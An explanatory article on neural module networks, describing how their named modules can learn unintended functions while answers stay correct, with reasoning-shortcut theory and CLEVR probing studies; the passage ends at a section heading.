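# Unfaithful intermediate steps in neural module networks and discrete-reasoning question answering

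## What is a neural module network, and what is it trained to do?

A neural module network is a machine learning model that answers a question by writing a short program and running it. Each instruction in the program is a small neural network, called a module, named after an operation such as "find", "filter" or "count". *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images. The conference version appeared as *Neural Module Networks* (2016), and other researchers later built versions for questions about written passages.

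Training usually checks only the final answer. When researchers measured the modules' outputs, they found that many modules were not performing the tasks they were named for, so a reader can't always follow the program step by step like ordinary code, as the names suggest.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training involves running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error, and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Most question-answering networks apply the same function to every question, but a neural module network assembles a different function for each question from a shared set of parts. For example, "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both use the part that locates dogs.

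### The parser and the executor

The model has two components. The parser turns a sentence into a program, and the executor runs the program on an image or a passage. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the model has to judge true or false. Its program is:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

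The program runs from the inside out. If the picture shows one black dog and one brown dog, the module find[dogs] should return both, and filter[black] should take those two and return only the black one. The count of all dogs should then be 2 and the count of black dogs 1, so equal returns False. The program forms a tree with equal at the top, and the find module appears on both branches with the same parameters.

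The 2015 model used an off-the-shelf grammar parser and hand-written rules to turn a question's grammatical structure into a program. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, still derived a few candidate programs from the grammar, but trained a network to choose among them. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained a network to write the whole program, one module at a time. For each module, their parser also assigns weights to the words of the question, so a single find module can find dogs, cars or spheres depending on which word has the weight. The 2015 design had a separate set of parameters for each.

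In their image experiments, Subramanian and colleagues gave the executor gold programs, which annotators or dataset builders judge correct, instead of using a parser. A module's errors therefore cannot come from a bad program.

### Why modules pass on probabilities

In a neural module network, find returns probabilities, whereas in ordinary code it would return a list of dogs. Subramanian and colleagues first run an object detector that proposes 36 rectangular boxes per photograph. Their task supplies two photographs at a time, so find[dogs] gives each of 72 boxes a probability of belonging in the answer to "where are the dogs?". The filter module then multiplies each box's probability by the score it gives that box for "black". For example, a box with 0.9 for "dogs" and 0.1 for "black" gets 0.09.

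The simplest version of count adds up the box probabilities and spreads the total into a distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to 72. The equal module then goes through every number k, multiplies the probability that the left count is k by the probability that the right count is k, and sums the products:

Pr(equal) = Σₖ Pr(left = k) × Pr(right = k)

In an invented example, the count of dogs is 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, while the count of black dogs is 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. The equal module then returns 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the model answers False.

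The modules use soft values so that the network can be trained. If the correct label is False, training should push the output of 0.26 towards 0. In the formula, the probability of there being just one dog is multiplied by 0.9, so lowering that probability reduces the output quickly. That probability depends on the numbers find gave to the boxes, which depend on find's parameters. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus, carries the correction back through equal and count to find and filter. If find returned a hard list of boxes, a tiny change to its parameters would usually leave the list unchanged, so there would be no indication of which way to adjust them.

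In this image model, only *find*, *filter*, *count* and two modules for relations between objects have learned parameters. The comparisons, logical operations and arithmetic are fixed formulas, so *equal* always computes the equality of its inputs. There is no similar guarantee for *find*, because what it computes depends on training.

The choice of program is harder to train, because a program either contains a filter module or does not. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and training makes programs that lead to good answers more probable. Another option is to run several likely programs and raise the total probability of the right answer across them. This approach, called maximum marginal likelihood, comes up again later.

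### Modules for text

Modules for reading comprehension distribute probability over the words of a passage, since text has no image boxes. Each word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is now almost always a contextualized representation, which *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) defines as a function of the entire input sentence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with "crane", which gets different vectors in "a crane is flying" and "a crane driver came". A word's vector therefore also carries information about the neighbouring words. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may already encode that the car is red.

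Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, designed a set of modules for such passages. These are the main ones, with "weights" standing for a probability distribution:

| Module | Input | Output | Intended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| find | weights on question words | weights on passage words | locate what the question words mention |
| filter | weights on question and passage words | weights on passage words | keep the mentions that meet a condition |
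| relocate | weights on question and passage words | weights on passage words | move from an event to one of its details, such as who did it |
| find-num | weights on passage words | weights on numbers in the passage | get the number attached to each mention |
| find-max-num | weights on passage words | weights on passage words | keep the mention with the largest number |
| count | weights on passage words | weights on the numbers 0 to 9 | count the mentions |

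The modules' input and output types limit which programs the parser can produce. For example, it cannot pass a date to a module that expects a number.

Their main example is the question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", which becomes:

`relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`

The brackets after find are empty because the parser supplies "field goal" as weights on the question's words. In an invented report of an American football game, Smith kicks a 45-yard field goal in the first quarter, then Jones kicks a 38-yard one and Smith a 25-yard one in the second. The find module should put weight on all three kicks. The filter module should remove the 45-yard kick, since it came in the first quarter. The find-max-num module should keep the longer of the remaining two, the 38-yard kick, and relocate should move the weight from that kick to the name "Jones". A last module,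 span, turns the weights into a stretch of text as the answer.

Picking a maximum is normally an all-or-nothing operation, and Gupta and colleagues needed a smooth version of it so that corrections could flow back. Their find-max-num module calls find-num to get a distribution over numbers, then computes how likely each number would be to come out largest if one drew three times from that distribution. For a number x, with x′ the next smaller one, this probability is

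Pr(number ≤ x)³ − Pr(number ≤ x′)³

One passage they ran through their trained model reports field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards. If the weight were spread evenly over the three, the formula would give 39 a probability of 19/27, about 0.70, against 0.26 for 38 and 0.04 for 31. Asked "How many yards was the longest field goal?", their model answered 39, and its find module had marked all the field goals. The same passage mentions a 40-yard touchdown pass, so if the find module had also marked touchdown passes, the model could have answered 40.

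### What the training data contains

These models are normally trained with end-task supervision, which marks only the final answer right or wrong. Auxiliary supervision is any additional training signal on the program or on a module's output. How much of each is available depends on the dataset, and most of the research on unfaithful modules uses three datasets.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 computer-rendered images of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It has 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. A typical one is "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Every question has a gold program, because the generator produced the program first and then translated it into English. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*,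 used these programs to train a parser. Their model reached 96.9% accuracy with all of the roughly 700,000 training programs and 88.6% with only 9,000, while crowd workers scored 92.6%. Hu and colleagues first trained their parser to imitate layouts derived from the gold programs and then let it explore. This gave 83.7% accuracy, compared with 69.0% when the parser had to discover programs from answers alone. Both projects used the gold programs to train only the parser, and the modules learned from answers.

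In NLVR2, the model gets two real photographs and a sentence written by a person, such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction", and must say whether the sentence is true. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, collected 107,292 examples with 29,680 unique sentences. They showed each writer four pairs of similar photographs and asked for a sentence true of two pairs and false of the other two, so the wording alone does not reveal the answer. The dataset came without programs, so Subramanian and colleagues derived gold programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples from step-by-step breakdowns that crowd workers had written for another project. Their basic model received those programs and the true-or-false labels. Each label gives very little information about what find,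 filter and count should each have returned.

DROP tests reading comprehension that needs some arithmetic, counting or sorting. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them football game summaries, and accepted only questions that an existing reading system got wrong. About two thirds of the answers are numbers. The workers supplied answers but no programs, so Gupta and colleagues used only some 21,800 questions of kinds their modules could express. They used hand-made patterns to produce programs for 10% of the training questions and target outputs for the number and date modules for 5%. They also added a training term that rewards number, date and relocate modules for focusing on text near the event in question. Their best model scored 77.4 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on this subset, slightly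 above the strongest conventional model they tested, which scored 76.5. With a simple addition-and-subtraction module, it scored 65.4 on the full DROP development data, compared with 72.8 for the same competitor. Subramanian and colleagues later trained an extended version on DROP with programs for 4,000 questions.

### The promise, and a warning from the start

The design was attractive partly because its parts could be reused. Berkeley AI Research's *Learning to Reason with Neural Module Networks* described it to a general audience as a network that could choose its own structure for each problem. Andreas and colleagues tested the design in 2015 on SHAPES, a small artificial dataset with 244 distinct yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. Their network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When they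 removed the longest questions from training, the network still answered 89.7% of them correctly, apparently by recombining modules it had learned on shorter ones.

The other attraction was that people could read the steps. If the model wrongly answers that all the dogs are black, a person should be able to check whether the output of find[dogs] missed a dog. Gupta and colleagues also argued that, in models for text, a developer can trace a mistake to one module and give that module more training, which a single undivided network does not allow. This argument requires each module to have learned the task it is named for, even if it sometimes makes errors.

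In the 2015 paper, Andreas and colleagues acknowledged that they had not built modules to perform the functions named in their labels, which they called "a notational convenience". A module labelled as a cat detector does not start out as one, and could just as well have learned to detect couches. They expected modules to learn their intended functions through training, because the same module has to work in many different questions. They reported that the colour detectors and attention shifts in their SHAPES network behaved as expected, but they supported this with an illustrated example and did not score module outputs across the dataset. Their follow-up paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, notes that the behaviour of its basic functions "is itself unknown". Hu and colleagues named modules after their "potential functionality" but did not restrict what they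 learned. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) groups neural modules with older image models whose way of combining steps it calls opaque, and contrasts them with systems in which a language model writes the program as code.

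## Why can the answer be right when the modules do the wrong thing?

The training loss of a neural module network depends only on what the whole program returns. In the simplest case it is

loss = −log Pr(correct answer)

where the probability comes from the module at the top of the program. The outputs of find, filter and count affect the loss only through this one number. If two sets of modules give the same final probabilities on every training example, they have the same loss, even if only one of them behaves as the module names suggest. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the modules inside the program get no direct feedback, so one module's errors pass on to the next.

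### How find can take over filter's job

The question "How many black dogs are there?" becomes `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. Given a photograph of one black dog and one brown dog, `find` should return both dogs and `filter` should keep only the black one, so `count` returns 1. But `find` could return only the black dog, and `filter` could pass its input through unchanged. `count` would then receive the same box and still return 1. The two versions give the same answer for every photograph, so answers to black-dog questions of this form can't distinguish them. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as two reasoning steps collapsing into one module.

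Other programs do separate them. For the same photograph, the results are:

| Program | Intended modules | Collapsed modules |
|---|---|---|
| `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` | 1 | 1 |
| `count(find[dogs])` | 2 | 1 |
| `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))` | False | True |

The last program, for "All the dogs are black", uses find[dogs] both alone and under filter. After the collapse, both branches contain the same boxes, so the two counts are equal and the model answers True for every picture, provided it is confident about the counts. The loss is then large whenever the correct label is False, and training changes the modules. Whether the collapse persists therefore depends on the mix of training questions, and some later methods add related questions to prevent it.

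A collapse can also be partial. Subramanian and colleagues show a basic network that correctly answers False to "All the dogs are black", although its find module missed one of the dogs. A complete collapse would most likely have produced True, so the filter module was probably still doing some filtering.

### How little a count reveals

A correct count leaves open which objects the model counted. If the object detector proposes 36 boxes for a photograph and the right count is 3, the number of different sets of three boxes is

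(36 × 35 × 34) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 7,140

All of them give the correct count. Soft values allow even more possibilities. If the find module gives each of the 36 boxes a probability of 1/12, the probabilities also add up to 3, though the module has not picked out any particular boxes.

The training signal also doesn't show which boxes are wrong. When the count module adds up the box probabilities, the loss depends only on their total, so its derivative is the same for every box. If the total is too low, the correction pushes all 36 probabilities up equally, whether a box contains a dog or a lamp post. Subramanian and colleagues write that the correct count gives the modules below it only "minimal feedback".

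Training can still work because the same find module has to produce the right totals on thousands of photographs. Choosing three boxes at random may give the right total for one photograph, but it won't work across the others. The errors that remain after training tend to be systematic. For example, a find module that marks each dog's head instead of the whole dog would count correctly as long as all the heads are visible. Subramanian and colleagues identify several network designs that make systematic errors easier to learn.

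### Four routes to misbehaviour

**Word vectors can include context.** In a contextualized representation, the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" may also encode "black". Given the vector for "dogs", find can therefore return black dogs for one question and brown dogs for another about the same photograph, which it could not do from the word alone. In Subramanian and colleagues' image model, a single network processes the words and the boxes together before any module runs, so the box vectors can also carry information about the sentence.

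This also weakens the test in the table above. The word "dogs" has a different vector in "How many dogs are there?" than in a sentence that mentions black, so find could return all dogs for the first and only black dogs for the second. A program that uses the same word twice, as in "All the dogs are black", still exposes the collapse because find receives the same vector both times.

In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, the find[llamas] module selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and the module was in effect detecting llamas that were eating. The same could happen in text, because Gupta and colleagues' find module compares question words with passage words using vectors that depend on context. In a question about the second quarter, "field goal" might match only the field goals that the passage places in the second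 quarter, and filter would then have nothing to remove.

**A later module redoes the work.** Layer-count, one of the count modules that Subramanian and colleagues tested, receives each box's probability from find or filter and also its visual features, which are numbers describing its contents. It multiplies each box's features by its probability, adds up the results, and passes the sum through small neural networks that output a count.

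If find gives every box the same probability, this sum still summarizes the whole picture, and Layer-count can learn to estimate the number of objects from it. Once its estimates are good, the loss is small and find receives hardly any correction. In one of their examples, find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the final count of three was still correct. A count module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate this way, because it has no other information about the picture.

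**An operation is missing.** The program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` locates the longest touchdown in a football report. If the designers leave out `find-max-num`, the program becomes `find[touchdown]`, but the correct answer is still the longest touchdown. Training then pushes `find` to select only the longest touchdown. Subramanian and colleagues trained a text model without sorting and comparison modules, and its `find[touchdown run]` missed a 2-yard touchdown run that it should have marked.

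A parser can cause the same problem by choosing a program that is too short. Gupta and colleagues consider the question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" If the parser produces only `relocate(find())`, training pushes these two modules to filter and compare as well. The badly trained modules then give the parser misleading feedback about which programs work, and learning can fail altogether.

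**A black-box module can replace the whole program.** Some DROP questions need reasoning that the available modules can't express, so Subramanian and colleagues tested a module called extract-answer, which predicts the answer directly from the passage's contextualized word vectors. A program can consist of this module alone. It then has no intermediate steps to inspect, the other modules learn nothing from that question, and the network that produces the word vectors learns to do the reasoning internally.

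The parser may learn to choose the black-box extract-answer program over modular ones. Gupta and colleagues train their model with maximum marginal likelihood, so each program gets credit in proportion to its probability times the probability it gives the correct answer. Suppose the parser assigns a probability of 0.5 each to extract-answer and a modular program. If extract-answer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the modular program gives it 0.1, the products are 0.30 and 0.05. Extract-answer then receives about 86% of the credit, and the parser becomes more likely to choose it.

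Subramanian and colleagues also ran experiments to close these routes, which a later section covers.

### The general theory of reasoning shortcuts

A similar problem occurs in neuro-symbolic AI. In a typical system, a neural network identifies concepts in an input, such as the objects in a picture, and a fixed logical rule turns them into a label. Training usually checks only the label.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of research on this problem, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neuro-symbolic system predicts labels accurately, and in line with the rules, but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts.

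Their main example is a self-driving car whose network detects green lights, red lights and pedestrians. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians stops in exactly the same situations as a correct one. But if someone reuses that network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

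*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives the definition in a compact form. Let c be the true concepts, β the rule that turns concepts into a label, and α the relabelling that the network has learned. A relabelling that changes some of the concepts is a shortcut if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for the concepts in the training data. The labels then contain no evidence for the true concepts over the relabelled ones.

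The collapse of find and filter is similar. If the concepts are the boxes that find returns, the rest of the program corresponds to β. When find returns only the black dogs, the concepts change but the count stays the same.

### Why more data may not help

A network trained to recognize handwritten digits with only their sums as labels can get the sums right while misreading the digits. If the only example is 0 + 1 = 1, the network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, since 1 + 0 is also 1. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 rules this out, because the swapped reading would give 1 + 1 = 2.

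Marconato and colleagues use a slightly larger puzzle with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Ten readings of the first two digits add up to 9, and six readings of the other two add up to 5. Together, 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

Adding more handwritten versions of the same two sums, however many, would leave all 60 readings possible, but adding two new sums is enough to rule out the wrong ones. 5 + 5 = 10 determines the reading of 5, and therefore of 4. 5 + 3 = 8 then determines the reading of 3, and therefore of 2.

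New combinations don't always help either. In the driving example, the training data could include every combination of lights and pedestrians, and the swap would still give the right labels. Marconato and colleagues report that, in general, even unlimited data and a correct rule do not guarantee that the network learns the right concepts if the rule gives the same label to several combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping.

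Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts, but the choice of task matters. Marconato and colleagues show that a shortcut remains in the four-digit puzzle even if the model must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second. They recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, and state that only the correct reading then fits. This is a mistake, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. The sum, the product and the comparison together would determine all four digits.

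These failures also occur in trained networks. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, gave a system called DeepProbLog the correct rules and trained it only on labels. They scored its labels and concepts with F1, for which 1 is perfect:

| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
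| Whether the sum is odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Classifying simplified CLEVR images by a logical formula | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The first task provably has no shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately, as it did here. In the other two, the label scores do not show that the concepts are wrong.

### What symmetries explain

A shortcut is a relabelling that leaves the answers unchanged, so one could try to find shortcuts by looking for symmetries in the rules. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat each training fact as a constraint and ask how many ways of assigning meanings to network outputs satisfy every constraint. Most of their analysis assumes that each output gets a different meaning.

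In one of their examples, a network has to assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, A, B, C and D, so that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. The intended assignment is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, but seven others also work. For instance, B and C can swap digits without changing either sum.

The natural check for shortcuts is to swap two digits in a valid assignment and see whether the result is still valid. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a set of constraints has no shortcuts, swapping any two digits must make the assignment invalid. This is because only one assignment is valid, and a swap produces a different one.

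However, they also show that passing the check is not enough. Their counterexample has three kinds of image, A, B and C, and three digits, 0, 1 and 2. The constraints are that B is one more than A and C is one more than B, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. There are three valid assignments:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moving all three digits one step around the circle breaks no constraint, although swapping any two does. This ambiguity remains even though the constraints link all three images. Labelling one image would be enough to rule out the two wrong assignments.

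Rotations and swaps are symmetries because they turn every valid assignment into another valid one. Takemura and colleagues note that constraints without such symmetries can still have several valid assignments. In August 2026, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* corrected their symmetry framework and examined when symmetries account for the alternative solutions in practice.

Researchers can also search for alternative assignments directly. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. Their search program took about half a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, but it stopped after 10,000 alternatives, a limit it reached on two driving tasks. For those two tasks, they used a small set of made-up examples instead of the full training data.

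Assuming that each output has a different meaning removes some shortcuts from the analysis. For example, a digit task with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 has no shortcuts under this assumption, but two without it. One of them reads 3 as 2 and reads both 2 and 4 as 3. Bortolotti and colleagues found that trained networks often merge concepts like this, so the assumption may exclude shortcuts that matter in practice.

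### When the operations are learned too

The theory fits neural module networks only loosely, because it usually assumes that the network learns the concepts while the rules stay fixed. A module network also learns some of its operations, such as filter and relocate. Takemura and colleagues state that their results apply only to systems with explicit rules.

Learning the operations adds a lot of freedom. Suppose a photograph has 36 boxes, of which three contain black dogs, seven contain other black things, and 26 contain nothing black. For simplicity, suppose also that find and filter each output yes or no for every box, and that training reveals exactly which three boxes should reach count.

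If filter is fixed and correct, find must include the three black dogs and leave out the seven other black things. It can include or leave out any of the remaining 26 boxes, because filter will remove them. This leaves 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible outputs for find. If filter is learned too, both modules must accept the three black dogs, and at least one must reject each of the other 33 boxes. There are three ways to do this for each box, so 3³³, or about 5.6 quadrillion, pairs of outputs give the right result. Other photographs and questions would rule out most of these pairs.

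Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to systems that learn both the concepts and the rule. They call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts. In a task that predicts whether the sum of two small digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if it is learned.

They also give an example of such a shortcut. Suppose the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A network could represent each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs, but it gives −1 for an even–odd pair, which is wrong. The network would have learned both the wrong concepts and the wrong operation.

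They then trained a network on these three kinds of pair. Its label F1 was 0.99 on new examples of the same kinds, but 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Adding labels for the digits raised the even–odd score to 0.40. When they also trained the rule directly on the correct digits, that score rose to 0.97.

Learning the operations does not always lead to shortcuts. The simplest joint shortcuts give each input one definite set of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if a task has no joint shortcuts of this kind, any network that fits the data perfectly has learned the right concepts and the right rule, up to a consistent renaming. In their experiments, a network that had to learn addition by itself reached a concept F1 of 0.99 on sums of two digits, but the same type of network reached only 0.09 on the odd-or-even task.

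The renaming matters more for module networks. In Bortolotti and colleagues' framework, a network may use its own numbering for the digits as long as its rule accounts for this, and researchers can match the numbers to the digits afterwards. The modules in a module network already have names, and a person reading the program will assume that the modules named "find" and "filter" perform those operations.

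## What did researchers find when they looked inside networks trained on CLEVR?

Researchers can use CLEVR to check whether modules do what their names suggest. The software that renders each picture records the position, shape, colour, size and material of every object, so researchers can work out what each step of a gold program should return. Johnson and colleagues, whose network answered nearly all CLEVR questions correctly, did not compare their modules' outputs with these expected results. Their evidence about the modules came from example pictures.

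### Gradient pictures and module swaps

The modules in these networks are hard to inspect. Each one returns a tensor, here a block of 25,088 numbers, with 128 for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid laid over the picture. Because the modules share a generic design, their structure doesn't determine in advance which of these numbers mark an object as selected.

Johnson and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly the answer scores respond to a small change in each grid cell of the last module's output. They then shaded the picture so that cells with a stronger effect appeared brighter. In their examples, the bright cells lay on the correct objects, even when the question described an object through several spatial relations.

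They also swapped single modules: purple for blue, left for right, and "and" for "or". Both the answers and the bright regions changed drastically, so they concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

A changed answer is weaker evidence than this suggests. Suppose two networks run the program `count(filter[cube](filter[purple](scene)))`, where `scene` supplies the picture. In one network, `filter[purple]` removes everything that isn't purple. In the other, it removes nothing and only adds a signal for "purple", which `count` later uses to ignore the other objects. Replacing `filter[purple]` with `filter[blue]` makes both networks count blue cubes instead of purple ones. The swap shows that this module controls which colour the network uses, but not which module does the selecting. The gradient pictures can't show that either, because they show the tensor after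 all the modules have run.

Gradient pictures of earlier steps have a different problem. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, made one for a step that selects a brown cylinder. When they replaced a later module that identifies colour with one that identifies size, the picture of the earlier step changed, even though that step's input and computation stayed the same.

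### Attention masks scored against the correct objects

Mascharka and colleagues built TbD-net, a network in which the modules that select objects can return only an attention mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each grid cell. A person can lay the mask over the picture and see what the module selected. Most of the learned modules also receive the picture's features directly, so the masks don't have to carry that information. Training used gold programs and answers, but no correct masks.

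The researchers generated 1,000 pictures and 10,000 questions to score the masks. They computed the centre of mass of each highlighted region and checked whether it fell on an object that the module should have selected. They summarized the results as precision, which falls when a module highlights wrong regions, and recall, which falls when it misses correct objects.

| Version of TbD-net | Answer accuracy | Recall | Precision |
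|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| With a penalty on attention | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| With the penalty and a finer grid | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The original network answered almost every question correctly, although its attention masks had a precision of only 0.41. Most of the errors were faint attention on the empty background, and precision on the objects alone was 0.95. Mascharka and colleagues think that later modules could ignore the background because it contained no objects, so nothing in training discouraged the stray attention. They added a small penalty on the total amount of attention, which removed most of the stray attention and more than doubled precision, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy therefore gave hardly any indication of how clean the masks were. Moving to a 28-by-28 grid then helped the modules separate objects close together.

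The centre-of-mass test is lenient, since a mask that covers only the middle of an object passes. The paper applies the test only to the Attention modules, which select objects by a property such as "metal". The paper gives example masks but no scores for Relate, which moves attention to objects in a given direction, and Same, which finds objects that share a property. The "and" and "or" modules are fixed formulas that take the smaller and larger of two mask values, respectively.

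The test leaves out the Query and Compare modules. Query reads off an object's properties and counts objects, and Compare checks whether two results match. Both return blocks of numbers that are hard to display. Mascharka and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because an idea like "what shape" has no location in the picture. But because the test leaves out Query, their scores can't show when it miscounts the objects in a correct mask.

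### A cube detector that relied on colour

High scores on familiar pictures can also hide what a module has learned. CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, restricts the colours of some shapes. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. After training on condition A, TbD-net answered 98.8% of questions correctly in that condition but 75.4% in condition B. Johnson and colleagues' network fell from 96.6% to 73.7%.

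With TbD-net, Mascharka and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy to particular modules. The network identified an object's shape correctly with probability 0.90 for the colour combinations of condition A and 0.22 for those of condition B. For colour, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. In one picture, the Attention[cube] module missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, because it had learned to use colour as well as shape to identify cubes.

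The training pictures explain why this went in only one direction. In condition A, colour is enough to tell a cube from a cylinder, but knowing that an object is a cube still leaves four possible colours. A cube module can therefore use colour instead of shape, while a colour module gains much less from shape.

After further training on 30,000 questions from condition B, answer accuracy was 96.9% in condition A and 96.3% in condition B. The probability of identifying shapes correctly rose to 0.81 for the new combinations but fell from 0.90 to 0.77 for the old ones, although answer accuracy in condition A dropped by only 1.9 points.

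### Steps that look clear and steps that are correct

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) judged the intermediate steps of a network called Stack-NMN by asking people whether they could follow them. At each step, Stack-NMN runs all its modules and takes a weighted average of their results, though in practice almost all the weight falls on one module. Averaging the results allows the choice of modules to be trained by backpropagation, with or without gold programs. They compared Stack-NMN with MAC, which repeats one general-purpose unit twelve times and has no named modules.

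The participants, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw the attention on the picture and on the question's words at every step for 200 examples from each network. They rated how well they understood what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, they predicted whether the network was right without seeing the answer. Half of the 200 examples in that test were failures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

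| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with gold programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN without gold programs | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The ± figures give 95% confidence intervals. The network with the clearest steps had the lowest prediction score, and its interval includes 50%. Only the version without gold programs was reliably above chance. The two versions of Stack-NMN differ by 8 points, with a margin of error of almost 10 if the samples are independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

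Hu and colleagues suspected that training on gold programs had led the network to produce an intuitive sequence of steps that may not be how it solves the problem. They could not test this with their clarity question, because a mask may be easy to follow and still highlight the wrong objects, or it may highlight the right ones while the answer depends on something else.

In *Found a Reason for me?*, Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2021) checked whether Stack-NMN's masks were correct. They created CLEVR-Answers, a set of new questions about CLEVR pictures with boxes around the objects that determine each answer. They then trained Stack-NMN with gold programs and turned its attention into separate regions. A region counted as correct if more than half of it lay inside a correct box.

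The network answered 96.2% of questions correctly, but its regions had an F1 score of only 59.1 out of 100. That score used the best mask in the reasoning process, which favoured the network. A stricter test, which also penalises regions much smaller than the object, gave 42.1. When Khan and colleagues changed how the network represents the picture, the first score rose to 75.9, while accuracy rose by only half a point.

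The coarse grid and approximate boxes probably lowered these scores somewhat. The scores aren't comparable with TbD-net's because the tests differ. They also concern only the objects the final answer depends on, so they don't show which module went wrong.

In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) let a variant of Stack-NMN learn the internal formulas of its modules. In a version with 90.5% accuracy, two of the six attention modules learned formulas that use only the question's text, so their attention maps give every part of the picture the same weight.

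### Reading out every intermediate step

The modules of Johnson and colleagues return tensors instead of masks, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) later found a way to turn those tensors into masks. In *CLEVR-Ref+*, they replaced CLEVR's questions with descriptions such as "The cyan cubes" and trained the same kind of network to mark the objects described. A final module called Segment converted the last tensor into a mask. After training, they attached Segment to every earlier module and compared the resulting masks with the correct ones.

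The researchers compared each module's mask with the correct one using intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The masks matched well after every type of module except Unique, which should pass on the one object selected so far. After Unique, the score fell by 0.66 on average, and the mask often appeared to cover everything except the selected object. The score rose again after the next module, which was always Relate or Same.

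Liu and colleagues guessed that Unique had become a preparation step for these two modules. This may be because only the first module in the network receives the picture. Relate can find the objects to the left of a cube only if the tensor it receives still contains them, so earlier modules have to pass on objects that they are supposed to have removed.

Liu and colleagues called their result the first "direct and quantitative proof" that neural modules behave as intended. It is the most complete check of intermediate steps on CLEVR scenes, but it has two limits. The training labels were masks, which, unlike one-word answers, show directly which objects the colour and shape filters should select. They also note that the method would not work for a network that answers questions, because modules such as Count discard the spatial layout that Segment needs.

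The other limit is that Segment is itself a trained network. A good mask shows that a tensor contains the right selection, but it may also contain other information that later modules use.

### Familiar operations in new combinations

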